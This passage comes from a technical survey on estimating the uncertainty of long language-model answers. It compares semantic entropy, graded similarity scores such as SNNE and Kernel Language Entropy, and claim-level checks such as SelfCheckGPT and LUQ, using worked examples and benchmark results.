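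This rule fixes the BSkyB case, because the full date entails the year and nothing contradicts anything. But it breaks the assumption that lets a program compare each new answer with only one member of a cluster. Suppose three sampled answers describe someone as "a composer", "a composer born in Lyon" and "a composer born in Lille". Both of the longer answers entail the short one, so each matches it. They contradict each other, so they do not match. The relation is not transitive, and the result depends on the order in which the program takes the answers:

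- If "a composer" comes first, it opens a cluster, and both longer answers match it and join. There is one cluster, and the entropy is 0.
- If "a composer born in Lyon" comes first, the short answer joins it but the Lille answer does not. There are two clusters, of sizes 2 and 1, and the entropy is 0.64. The same happens with Lille first.

Of the six possible orders, two give 0 and four give 0.64. Strict bidirectional entailment gives three clusters and 1.10 in every order.

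The error can be much larger. Suppose one of ten answers is "a composer" and the other nine each add a different birthplace, so at least eight birthplaces are wrong. If the vague answer comes first, all ten answers land in one cluster and the entropy is 0, which indicates no uncertainty. In any other order, there are nine clusters and the entropy is 2.16. If the order is random, the vague answer comes first one time in ten.

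Vague statements also attract agreement in real texts. In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared Wikipedia articles about the novel *Dracula*, translated from several languages. The French article disagreed with the others about the nationality of the novel's author, Bram Stoker. When they ranked the sentences by agreement with the other articles, the top sentence gave Stoker's name and the year of publication but not his nationality.

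A program could require a new answer to match every member of a cluster. For the three composer answers, this gives an entropy of 0.64 in every order. In other cases the entropy can still depend on the order, even when no answers contradict each other. Suppose the answers are "born in Lyon", "a composer born in Lyon", "a composer" and "a composer who died in 1920", where each matches only its neighbours in the list. Processed in that order, they form two clusters of two, with an entropy of 0.69. If the program takes the second and third answers first, those two form a cluster, the other two each stay alone, and the entropy is 1.04. The averages that Kaur and colleagues use are more lenient. If entailment probabilities were always 0 or 1, the Lyon and Lille answers would share a cluster whenever "a composer" came first or second, as it does in four of the six orders.

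One-way entailment has a more basic limit for long answers. It helps only when one answer contains the other, and long answers mostly overlap in part. If two biographies have five facts each, neither can contain the other unless they are equal, so the looser rule changes nothing in the fifteen-fact example, and ten samples still usually score 2.30. Variation in length helps only a little. If the model picks its facts at random, a biography with three of the fifteen facts fits inside one with seven about 8% of the time.

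One could relax the rule further and merge any two answers that do not contradict each other. In the fifteen-fact example, the accurate model would then score 0. The model that invents its details, with ten equally likely versions of each, would still score high, because two of its biographies contradict each other about 88% of the time. This rule can therefore separate the two models, which strict equivalence cannot do. But it works only if the answers tend to cover the same topics. If each answer invents facts about a topic the others leave out, the answers do not contradict each other, and they get the same score as accurate ones. The rule is also not transitive, since a vague answer can be compatible with two answers that contradict each other.

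### Whether extra detail should count

Ignoring extra detail makes most sense when the question is narrow. Someone who asks for the capital of France wants one fact, and a remark about the city's history does not change the answer. Many marking schemes ignore such additions. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), for example, has a language model accept an answer that gives more or less than the reference, as long as what it gives is correct. Treating answers as different because one has extra detail would penalise a model for including more than was asked.

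This argument fails for biographies because the added claim may be the false one. Judges who compare only core claims do badly on biographies for the same reason. Two biographies can agree on ten well-known facts while one of them adds an invented prize. A rule that ignores extra detail groups them together and so ignores the difference between them, which is the only sign of the error.

Research on automatic summaries gives some evidence for distrusting additions. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) count any statement that the source document does not support as an inconsistency, even if it is true. They justify this with earlier findings that when summarising models of that period departed from the source, they mostly got the facts wrong. Current models are far better, so the proportion of departures that are wrong may have changed.

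Whether added or omitted content counts as an inconsistency also affects how good a judge appears to be. Schuster and colleagues replaced the NLI model in the method of Laban and colleagues with their own. The average result over six sets of summaries improved by 1.2 points, but the result on one set fell by almost ten. They suspect that the drop came from that set's labels, which treat any added or omitted content as an inconsistency, whether or not it is correct.

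Neither policy suits all extra detail, because the model may include the same detail in only some samples or state a different detail each time. Suppose one BSkyB answer gives only the year, and two give full dates. If the two dates are the same, nothing suggests an error. If they differ, at least one is wrong. The strict rule gives 0.64 in the first case and 1.10 in the second, so it flags a possible error both times. The looser rule gives 0 in the first case, but it also gives 0 in the second if the program happens to process the year-only answer first. To treat both cases correctly, a program has to compare the full dates with each other and set aside the year-only answer. It can do this only if it scores the date separately from the rest of the answer.

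### Judging entailment between long texts

The judge has made few mistakes so far, but long texts make its task harder. An NLI model judges whether one text, the *premise*, entails another, the *hypothesis*. The original method's DeBERTa model was trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Schuster and colleagues report that MNLI's premises average 28 tokens and its hypotheses 13. The hypotheses in the other four training sets they used are about as short. The biographies that Farquhar and colleagues collected average 442 characters, or roughly 110 to 150 tokens, so comparing two of them gives the model a hypothesis around ten times as long as those it was trained on.

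The length of the hypothesis is a bigger problem than the length of the premise. Schuster and colleagues took a model trained on sentence pairs and tested it on DocNLI, a set of longer texts. Its performance depended heavily on the length of the hypothesis. With hypotheses of at most 20 tokens, it did well even when the premise was much longer than anything in its training. They suggest that a long hypothesis is harder because it probably contains several claims, any of which may be in doubt. Bidirectional entailment cannot avoid long hypotheses when the answers are long, because each answer serves as the hypothesis once.

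Performance on long premises fell sharply only near the model's input limit. Such models typically accept 512 tokens, so two answers of about 250 tokens each would fill the input. Programs usually cut off text beyond the limit, so a disagreement in the last lines may never reach the model. Schuster and colleagues tested short hypotheses against premises that exceeded the limit. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines how many entailments a model finds with how many of the entailments it reports are correct. The model scored 0.21 when they gave it the whole text and 0.41 when they compared the hypothesis with one sentence of the premise at a time.

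Even below the limit, a model can miss one unsupported sentence among several supported ones. Laban and colleagues describe a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the source document. An NLI model given both texts whole put the probability of entailment at 0.91. When they split the texts into sentences, the highest entailment probabilities for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. Unlike the errors caused by extra detail, this one merges answers that differ, so a pair of contradictory biographies could end up in one cluster.

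On their whole benchmark, the model trained on MNLI had a balanced accuracy of 56.4% when it compared whole texts, where 50% is chance. It reached 71.2% when it compared single sentences of the summary with two-sentence blocks of the document. Another model was trained on both MNLI and VitaminC, a dataset containing nearly identical passages where one supports a claim and the other contradicts it. That model scored 72.1% on whole texts and gained at most one point from splitting them. The weakness on whole texts therefore comes largely from the training data and is not an unavoidable effect of length.

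When texts are split into sentences, the sentences can still partially overlap. Schuster and colleagues changed one sentence in an English Wikipedia article and tried to find it by comparing the article with ten versions translated from other languages. Ranking sentences by how strongly another article contradicted them put the altered sentence first in 68% of 824 cases, compared with 17% for a random ranking. Ranking them by how little support they had did worse than chance. The altered sentences still contained true facts, which the other articles supported.

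*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares methods for finding faults in RAGTruth, a set of answers that language models wrote from source texts. A DeBERTa model that compared texts pair by pair found 64% of the faults, while a language model found 91.5%. A program that combined many DeBERTa judgements into a graph found 92.7%, so the way a method uses an entailment model can matter as much as the model itself. But the graph's DeBERTa model treated reworded statements as unsupported, so the graph failed on tasks that involve paraphrase, which is very common among sampled answers to the same prompt.

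Encoders also become less sensitive to changes in meaning as texts get longer. *ALEE* (2026) tests whether they can tell a faithful version of a text from one with a single sentence changed in meaning. Average accuracy was about 15% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences in one collection and 16% lower in another, even though the change was the same size.

General-purpose language models can read far longer inputs, but some comparisons remain difficult for them. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests something close to containment. It gives a model an original text and a shortened copy, asks which parts are missing, and reports that language models have trouble with this on inputs that average 5,000 tokens. A judge that overlooks a missing claim would treat {a, b, c} and {a, b, c, d} as equal. The models tested in *AbsenceBench* are more than a year old, and its texts are poems, number sequences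 and code changes, so the difficulty may be smaller for current models and ordinary prose.

Longer outputs do not always make other kinds of judgement less accurate. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) finds that the effect of length depends on the dataset, and some judges do better on longer outputs. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges had to choose the better of two responses to a long context. GPT-5.6 was right about 81% of the time at every length, while a small judge with 4 billion parameters fell from 78% at 4,000 tokens to 44% at 64,000, though the 44% is based on only nine items. Choosing the better response is easier in one respect than testing for equivalence, because a judge can prefer one text without noticing every difference between the two.

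None of these works tests a judge on whether two long answers entail each other in both directions. The closest evidence comes from *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment*, which checked its language-model judge on 500 single facts. The judge was right about 92% of the facts in short answers and 94% of those in long ones. This fits Schuster and colleagues' finding that a short hypothesis can still be checked against a long text.

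An accuracy of 94% per fact is still too low for comparing whole answers, because a judge's errors compound over the claims just as real disagreements do. If two answers make the same 20 claims in different words, the judge recognises each match 94% of the time in each direction, and its errors are independent, then it labels the answers equivalent only 8% of the time.

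## Whether graded similarity between whole answers solves the problem

Strict matching fails because one difference among many claims counts as much as a complete change of subject. The smallest fix is to keep comparing whole answers but score how similar each pair is, usually from 0 to 1, and compute uncertainty from these scores instead of from clusters. Two biographies that share most of their claims then indicate less uncertainty than two that share none.

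### Scores without clusters

Nguyen and colleagues call their version Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy (SNNE). For M sampled answers a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>M</sub> to a question x, it is

$$SNNE(x) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ln\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp\left(\frac{f(a_i,a_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here f is the similarity of two answers, given the question, and τ is a positive constant. The inner sum adds up one answer's similarities to all the answers, including itself, with the exponential giving extra weight to the large ones. Its logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so an answer's closest neighbours matter most and one odd answer has little effect. The outer sum averages over the answers, and the minus sign makes the score high when answers have few close neighbours. When τ is large, the extra weight disappears and the score ranks questions by the average similarity.

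Discrete semantic entropy is a special case, obtained by setting f = τ ln(1/M) for two answers in the same cluster and f = −∞ for two answers in different clusters. Then exp(f/τ) is 1/M within a cluster and 0 between clusters, so the inner sum for an answer in cluster C is |C|/M, the cluster's share of the samples. Averaging −ln(|C|/M) over the answers gives discrete semantic entropy.

In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) arrange the similarities between answers in a matrix, scale it so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and take the entropy of its eigenvalues. M unrelated answers give M equal eigenvalues and an entropy of ln M, while identical answers give a single nonzero eigenvalue of 1 and an entropy of zero. Their best version uses an NLI model's labels to link answers in a network, and the similarity of two answers also depends on indirect routes between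 them. They prove that a suitable matrix reproduces semantic entropy for any clustering.

The table shows both scores for three answers that each form their own cluster. In one case every pair has a similarity of 0.95, and in the other 0.05. The last row uses the similarities directly as the matrix.

| Score | Nearly identical answers | Nearly unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 1.10 | 1.10 |
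| SNNE, τ = 1 | −2.07 | −1.57 |
| Entropy of the eigenvalues | 0.17 | 1.10 |

Discrete semantic entropy is ln 3 in both cases. SNNE can be negative, and only the order of its values matters. For three answers with τ = 1, SNNE ranges from −2.10 when they are identical to −1.55 when they have nothing in common.

### Gains on short outputs

Nguyen and colleagues compared these scores on five question-answering sets, two summarisation sets and two translation sets, with ten sampled answers per input. The table gives averages for their two main models. The measure is AUROC for question answering and again the prediction rejection ratio, based on BERTScore, for summarisation and translation.

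| Task and model | Discrete semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy | Average word overlap | SNNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Question answering, Phi-3-mini | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Summarisation, Phi-3-mini | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Translation, Phi-3-mini | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

On four further models, SNNE improved on discrete semantic entropy by 0.01 to 0.02 in question answering. A version that also uses the model's probabilities did about as well as the plain one. The large gain was in summarisation, where semantic entropy had done worst.

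Kernel Language Entropy did better in its own evaluation, which covered 60 combinations of model and question set. For Llama 2 70B Chat, the largest model, the method's mean AUROC over five question sets was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy. But the evaluation used only question answering and did not test longer texts.

The gain on summarisation depends on the similarity measure. By default, SNNE uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order and compares its length with theirs. ROUGE-L does not measure meaning. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced it with an NLI model's entailment probability, the summarisation result fell from 0.64 to 0.57, about the same as the 0.58 for average word overlap. Sentence encoders gave 0.56.

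The formula seems to matter less. Raising τ from 0.1 to 100 changed the results by less than 0.01 on every task. At τ = 100, SNNE with ROUGE-L should rank questions almost exactly as average word overlap does. Yet for Phi-3-mini in question answering, it reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.75 for the separate word-overlap baseline. Some other difference, perhaps in how the two programs compute the overlap, must explain most of that gap.

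The marking may also have favoured word overlap. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that when an uncertainty score and a correctness measure share a bias, the AUROC is systematically wrong and can make the score look better than it is. Nguyen and colleagues marked an answer correct if enough of its words matched the reference answer. A long correct answer can fail this test because of its extra words, and long answers also tend to overlap less with one another. For summaries, both of their quality measures are higher when the text resembles a reference, so a model that uses stock phrases could score well on quality and similarity without getting its facts right.

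Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, tested the average ROUGE-L overlap between samples on XSum, a set of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, and measured quality with AlignScore, a model that judges whether the summary agrees with the article. The overlap's prediction rejection ratio was 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Gemma 2 9B, hardly better than a random order. Perplexity, which needs only the token probabilities of a single answer, reached 0.37 and 0.35. They did not test SNNE, but its small dependence on τ suggests it would have done little better with the same similarity measure.

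### How the scores change with length

Vashurin and colleagues mainly studied whether uncertainty scores rise or fall with output length for reasons unrelated to quality. They rescaled the scores and lengths of about 2,000 outputs per dataset, then fitted a straight line to score against length. For Llama-3.1-8B on translation, the slope for the negative log-probability of the whole output was between 0.33 and 0.52, so longer translations looked less certain, although their quality hardly changed with length. For average word overlap, the slopes on translation were between −0.16 and 0.09 across three models, and on XSum they were below 0.03.

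Uncertainty from word overlap rose clearly with length only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with slopes of 0.22 and 0.28. Accuracy also fell with length there, so some rise was justified. Subtracting the fitted line from each score greatly improved the scores based on log-probability but barely changed the results for word overlap. Whole-answer similarity therefore has little length bias on these tasks, but it can still be a poor guide to errors, as the results on XSum show.

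Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison by length in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. They sorted the outputs of two models on seven datasets by number of characters and divided them into groups of roughly equal size. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for the four groups with the longest outputs, with AlignScore as the measure of quality.

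| Score | 25–85 characters | 86–138 | 139–210 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Average word overlap | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Average similarity, from entailment | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Average similarity, from contradiction | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

In the longest group, the number of clusters lost most of its usefulness, as expected if many inputs saturate. A graded version of the cluster count, computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix of entailment scores, still reached 0.62. Semantic entropy also lost more than the average entailment score did. These results are the best evidence that graded similarity partly solves the problem.

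The biographies used by Farquhar and colleagues average 442 characters and would fall in the longest group, but this part of the benchmark has no biographies. GSM8K is the only dataset with long reference texts, so the group probably consists largely of worked solutions to mathematics problems, along with some long translations. A worked solution leads to one final answer, and the original sentence fixes a translation's content, so neither leaves the model much choice about which facts to mention. The groups also mix datasets in different proportions, so part of the change from one column to the next may come from the task rather than the length.

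Nguyen and colleagues did not test answers of several sentences. They suggest scoring each sentence of such answers separately and combining the results into one number, but call this approach naive. It would also need a way to decide which sentences to compare, since two samples may cover different topics in their second sentence.

### Different facts and false facts

Graded similarity removes the ceiling of ln M, but similarity still falls when a model merely selects different facts. In the earlier example, the model knows fifteen facts and mentions five, so two of its biographies share a third of their facts on average. Suppose a second model always covers the same five topics but has three equally likely versions of each fact, at most one of them correct. Its biographies also share a third of their facts on average. If f is the shared proportion, τ is 1 and there are ten samples, SNNE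 is about −2.74 for both models, although the first is always right and the second is wrong on at least two thirds of its claims.

With real text, the comparison could favour the wrong model. Two sentences that give different birth years for the same person share nearly all their words, while a sentence about her birth and one about her prizes share few. The contradictory biographies would therefore have higher ROUGE-L similarity than the accurate ones, and the accurate model would get the higher SNNE uncertainty score.

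Nikitin and colleagues reduce this problem by treating neutral pairs differently from contradictory ones. For each direction of a pair, they add 1 to the link between the two answers for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, as labeled by an NLI model. Pairs with the same meaning get a link of 2, pairs in which one answer contains the other get 1.5, partly overlapping pairs get 1, and contradictory pairs get 0. With a perfect NLI model, ten accurate biographies would get a lower uncertainty score than ten contradictory ones. They would still score higher than ten copies of a single biography, and invented claims about topics that the other samples leave out would look the same as true ones. The approach also needs an NLI model that finds contradictions in long texts, and in the LM-Polygraph benchmark the similarity based on contradiction dropped to 0.20 for the longest outputs.

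A single false detail creates the opposite problem, because it affects similarity less as the text gets longer. Suppose ten samples are identical except that five give one year of birth and five give another. The table compares their SNNE, computed with ROUGE-L and τ = 1, to that of ten identical answers.

| Length of each answer | Similarity of the two versions | Increase in SNNE | Discrete semantic entropy |
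|---|---|---|---|
| The year alone | 0 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| 8 words | 0.875 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| 100 words | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.69 |

The model is equally unsure of the year in all three cases. Clustering with a perfect judge gives ln 2 at every length, so here the yes-or-no test does better than the graded score that replaces it. Varying the choice of facts in the fifteen-fact example raises SNNE by 0.56, more than a hundred times the increase from the doubtful year in a 100-word text.

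A better measure of similarity would help only if it gave great weight to small factual changes. Vashurin and colleagues point out that word-overlap measures such as ROUGE-L score two texts as similar even when a negation in one reverses its meaning. Encoders often have the same weakness, and *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* had to use special training to lower the similarity of short answers that differed in their key fact.

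### Showing or withholding an answer

Even an accurate score for the whole answer cannot show which claim is doubtful, but many systems may not need that detail. A system that must either show an answer or pass the question to a person makes one decision per answer, so one number may be enough. The prediction rejection ratio measures how useful a score is for this decision, and graded scores did better on it than semantic entropy in most of the comparisons above.

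The score needs a cut-off, but a value such as −2.07 has no meaning by itself. For the LM-Polygraph benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues use outputs of known quality to fit a curve that converts each score into an expected quality without changing the order of the outputs. The operator can then withhold every output whose expected quality is below a chosen level. This works best when the answer has one main point, as in a translation or a reply to a narrow question, because a serious error then spoils the whole answer.

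For a biography, the operator has to decide how many errors are acceptable. If each text makes 20 claims, and each claim independently has a 0.95 probability of being right, only 36% of texts contain no error. A system that withheld every text with an error would discard the other 64%, nearly nine in ten of which would contain just one or two false claims. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* lists revising an unsupported answer as another use of uncertainty scores. Revising a long text would keep most of its correct claims, but the system would first have to find the doubtful ones.

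## Checking each claim against the other sampled answers

To find the doubtful claims in a long text, a program needs a score for each claim. *Claim-response scoring* provides one by changing what the program compares. Clustering depends on whether two whole answers mean the same thing. Claim-response scoring depends on whether the other sampled answers support one particular claim. In its simplest form, the score of a claim c is the share of the M other answers r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>M</sub> that entail it:

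$$\text{support}(c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[r_j \text{ entails } c]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the answer entails the claim and 0 otherwise. A low score marks the claim as doubtful.

### Entailment in one direction

The other answer only has to entail the claim, so any extra detail it contains doesn't reduce its support for that claim. If the answer being checked is {a, b, c}, the longer answer {a, b, c, d} supports all three claims, and the partly overlapping answer {a, b, e} supports a and b. In the BSkyB example, every answer supports the claim that the service launched in 1998, and only the more specific claim that it launched on 1 October loses support.

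Agreement on one claim also doesn't depend on agreement about the rest. Two 50-claim answers with an agreement rate of 0.9 per claim almost never match as wholes, but on average 90% of the other answers still support each claim, just as they would with five-claim answers. A single doubtful detail also remains detectable in a longer text. Suppose ten biographies differ only in the year of birth, and five give one year and five give another. Four of the nine other answers then support the year in any one biography, so that claim scores 0.44 and every other claim scores 1, whether the biography has eight words or a hundred.

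The judge's task also becomes easier, because its hypothesis is now one short statement. Schuster and colleagues found that NLI models can handle long premises when the hypothesis is this short. But checking 50 claims against nine other answers takes 450 judgements, whereas clustering ten answers requires comparing at most 45 pairs.

### From SelfCheckGPT to LUQ

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, introduced this kind of check, with sentences as the units instead of claims. One version uses an NLI model. For a sentence s and a sampled answer r<sub>j</sub>, it computes

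$$P(\text{contradict} \mid s, r_j) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e}+e^{z_c}}$$

where z<sub>c</sub> and z<sub>e</sub> are the model's raw scores for contradiction and entailment. The formula leaves out the neutral label. The sentence's score is the average over all the sampled answers, and a high value signals an error. Another version asks a language model whether the sampled answer supports the sentence and records 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for any other reply.

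The researchers had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and drew 20 further samples for each. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve. Random scoring would give an area equal to the proportion of sentences that belong to the target class. The middle column covers a harder task, finding seriously wrong sentences in passages that are not entirely invented. The last column gives the correlation between each passage's average score and the annotators' average rating of it.

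| Score | Wrong sentences | Seriously wrong sentences in mixed passages | Correlation by passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.73 | 0.30 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Samples, NLI model | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Samples, ChatGPT as judge | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Real Wikipedia paragraph, ChatGPT as judge | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The samples worked well for detecting passages that GPT-3 had made up entirely, but much less well for finding the errors in mixed passages, which is harder and more useful. The last row uses the opening paragraph of the real article instead of the samples. Its lead on mixed passages roughly measures what the model's own samples cannot reveal. The judge also makes errors. When GPT-3 and ChatGPT judged the same 7,632 pairs of sentence and sample, they agreed on only 82%. These results are dated, since few current models would get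 three in four sentences wrong.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, turned the method into a score for the whole answer. They compute

$$P(\text{entail} \mid s, r') = \frac{e^{z_e}}{e^{z_e}+e^{z_c}}$$

for each sentence s of an answer and each other answer r′. The average over sentences and other answers is the answer's confidence, C(r<sub>i</sub>). Every one of the M + 1 answers takes a turn as the checked answer, and the uncertainty is

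$$U = \frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{i=1}^{M+1}\bigl(1 - C(r_i)\bigr)$$

The LUQ paper uses entailment rather than contradiction because an answer can be irrelevant without contradicting anything, and it treats irrelevance as a sign of uncertainty. But its formula leaves out the neutral label, so the probabilities of entailment and contradiction add up to 1 and the choice between them makes no difference. In their formulas, LUQ differs from the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT only in averaging over all the answers.

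Zhang and colleagues tested LUQ on biographies from six models, which averaged 206 to 307 words and 36 to 52 facts. They measured accuracy with FActScore, which splits a text into single facts and computes the share that Wikipedia supports. The correlation between uncertainty and accuracy ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, where −1 would be perfect. SelfCheckGPT's correlations ranged from −0.53 to −0.85 and were slightly weaker for every model. Although the accuracy figure covers only the first answer, averaging the uncertainty scores of all the answers predicted it better than using that answer's score alone. LUQ may therefore work largely by detecting people about whom a model's answers are generally unreliable, and a high correlation does not show that it can locate the errors in one biography.

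The experiment is also a rare test of clustering on long texts. The number of clusters had correlations with accuracy of between −0.08 and −0.53. Semantic entropy, which the researchers could compute only for the three open models, reached −0.51 to −0.59, compared with −0.72 to −0.78 for LUQ. Saturation could explain the cluster count's weak correlations, but Zhang and colleagues report that whole-answer comparisons made long texts look too similar, so the NLI model may instead have merged answers that differed. They do not give the cluster sizes, which would show which of these happened.

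A sentence can combine a true claim with a false one, and a single score then has to cover both. LUQ-Atomic addresses this by having ChatGPT split the checked answer into claims first. LUQ-Pair keeps the sentences but shortens the premise. It compares a sentence with each sentence s′ of the other answer and takes the best result:

$$P(\text{entail} \mid s, r') = \max_{s' \in r'} P(\text{entail} \mid s, s')$$

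LUQ-Atomic improved on LUQ by 0.02 to 0.06 for all six models, and LUQ-Pair by 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers warn that LUQ-Atomic's larger gain may be partly unfair, because it and FActScore both use ChatGPT to split the text. LUQ-Pair can miss support for a claim when two sentences of the other answer support it together but neither does alone.

### A graph of claims and answers

A count of supporting answers doesn't show which answers support a claim. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues try to use that information in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*. Their program splits several sampled answers into claims, merges claims that repeat each other, and builds a graph with one node for each answer and one for each remaining claim. It links an answer to a claim if the answer entails the claim. The number of links at a claim, called its degree, is proportional to the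 simple support score.

Of the alternatives they tried, *closeness* worked best. If every node can be reached from every other, the closeness of a claim v is

$$\text{closeness}(v) = \frac{|V|-1}{\sum_{u} d(v,u)}$$

where |V| is the number of nodes and d(v, u) is the number of links on the shortest path from v to u. Take three answers, {a, b, c, x}, {a, b, c} and {a, y}. One answer supports x and one supports y, so their support is equal. The distances from x to the other seven nodes add up to 17, and those from y add up to 21. The closeness of x is 7/17 = 0.41 and that of y is 7/21 = 0.33. The claim x ranks higher because it comes from an answer that otherwise agrees with its neighbours.

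That is sensible if errors tend to occur together in the same sample, but it favours the wrong claim if x is an invented prize in an otherwise conventional biography. Closeness also favours claims from answers that make many claims, whether or not those claims are supported. If the third answer makes five unsupported claims instead of one, each of them has a closeness of 11/29 = 0.38, and the closeness of x falls to 11/33 = 0.33.

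Jiang and colleagues tested the scores on individual claims, which is closer to what a reader needs than a correlation across biographies. They asked for texts about 100 people from FActScore and 100 subjects from the more varied PopQA, and each setting yielded over 2,000 claims on average. GPT-4-Turbo labelled the claims by checking them against Wikipedia. The table gives the AUROC with ten answers per text and includes results from a third dataset, Natural Questions.

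| Test set | Model | Simple support | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | GPT-3.5 | 0.852 | 0.898 |
| FActScore | GPT-4 | 0.839 | 0.855 |
| FActScore | Llama-3-70B | 0.829 | 0.867 |
| PopQA | GPT-3.5 | 0.789 | 0.809 |
| PopQA | GPT-4 | 0.771 | 0.800 |
| PopQA | Llama-3-70B | 0.756 | 0.784 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 | 0.683 | 0.682 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-4 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3-70B | 0.735 | 0.746 |

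Most of the performance comes from simple support. Closeness adds up to 0.05 on biographies and almost nothing on Natural Questions, where the automatic labels were less reliable. Part of the gain probably comes from breaking ties, because with five answers many claims have the same number of supporting answers. Adding the model's own stated confidence to simple support also breaks ties, and it raised the AUROC for GPT-3.5 on FActScore from 0.835 to 0.870, compared with 0.892 for closeness. In a broader comparison, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) found that simple claim-response scoring matched or beat the more complex methods.

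### What silence means

An answer that does not entail a claim may contradict it or may not mention the subject. The simple support score treats both cases alike, and the graph has no link in either case. This is the main difficulty of claim-response scoring, because sampled answers include different content and so often omit a claim's subject.

For the model that knows fifteen facts and mentions five in each answer, only a third of the other samples support a true claim on average. Average support is also a third for the model that always covers the same five topics but gives one of three equally likely versions of each, most of them wrong. Splitting the answers into claims removes saturation, but simple support still cannot distinguish these two models.

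Bouchard and colleagues describe three common ways to handle sampled answers that don't address a claim. Let p<sub>e</sub> and p<sub>c</sub> be the probabilities that an NLI model gives to entailment and contradiction. Averaging p<sub>e</sub> over the sampled answers counts omissions against the claim. Averaging p<sub>e</sub>/(p<sub>e</sub> + p<sub>c</sub>), the formula in LUQ, is meant to drop neutral verdicts. Averaging 1 − p<sub>c</sub> counts only contradictions.

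Suppose that another answer mentions the subject of a claim with probability m and, if it does, agrees with the claim with probability a and otherwise contradicts it. With a perfect judge, the expected scores are

- m × a if silence counts against the claim,
- a if the program drops neutral verdicts,
- 1 − m(1 − a) if only contradictions count.

Dropping neutral verdicts appears to be the right choice because it separates the model's consistency about a fact from whether its answers mention it. Dropping them becomes a problem when few or none of the answers mention the subject.

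Take an invented biography that makes four claims about a woman: that she was a composer, was born in Lille, studied in Vienna and won a state prize in 1931. She was in fact born in Lyon, and the prize is made up. The model's three other samples describe her as follows:

1. a composer, born in Lyon, who studied in Vienna;
2. a composer, born in Lyon, who wrote two operas;
3. a composer, born in Lille, who taught in Geneva.

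| Claim | True | Verdicts of samples 1, 2, 3 | Silence counts against | Neutral dropped | Only contradictions count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | yes | entailed, entailed, entailed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Born in Lille | no | contradicted, contradicted, entailed | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Studied in Vienna | yes | entailed, neutral, neutral | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Won a prize in 1931 | no | neutral, neutral, neutral | 0 | no score | 1 |

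Counting a sample's failure to mention a claim as evidence against it flags the invented prize, but also makes the studies in Vienna look as doubtful as the wrong birthplace. Counting only contradictions removes the doubt about Vienna but gives the prize a perfect score. Dropping neutral verdicts ranks the other three claims correctly but leaves no evidence for scoring the prize. It also gives Vienna a perfect score based on one sample, and the score doesn't show that there is less evidence for Vienna than for "composer".

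The best rule here depends on whether the unmentioned prize is real. If it is invented, counting silence against a claim gives an AUROC of 0.875 on these four claims, and counting only contradictions gives 0.75. If it were real but obscure, counting silence would give 0.5 and counting only contradictions would give 1.

The formula p<sub>e</sub>/(p<sub>e</sub> + p<sub>c</sub>) counts a sample that doesn't mention the claim as much as any other, but the sample's value then depends on tiny entailment and contradiction probabilities. If an NLI model gives 0.97 to neutral, 0.02 to entailment and 0.01 to contradiction, the ratio is 0.67. If the two small numbers swap places, it is 0.33. LUQ would therefore give the invented prize an almost arbitrary score.

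A version of SelfCheckGPT handles this more carefully. It writes multiple-choice questions about a sentence, has a separate model answer them from each sampled passage, and weights each passage by the probability that it contains an answer. A passage that doesn't cover the subject therefore counts for little. Adding these weights raised the correlation with the annotators' passage scores from 0.56 to 0.61, though it improved detection of wrong sentences by only about 0.01. The answers come from passages already sampled, whereas in question-based scoring the model writes new ones.

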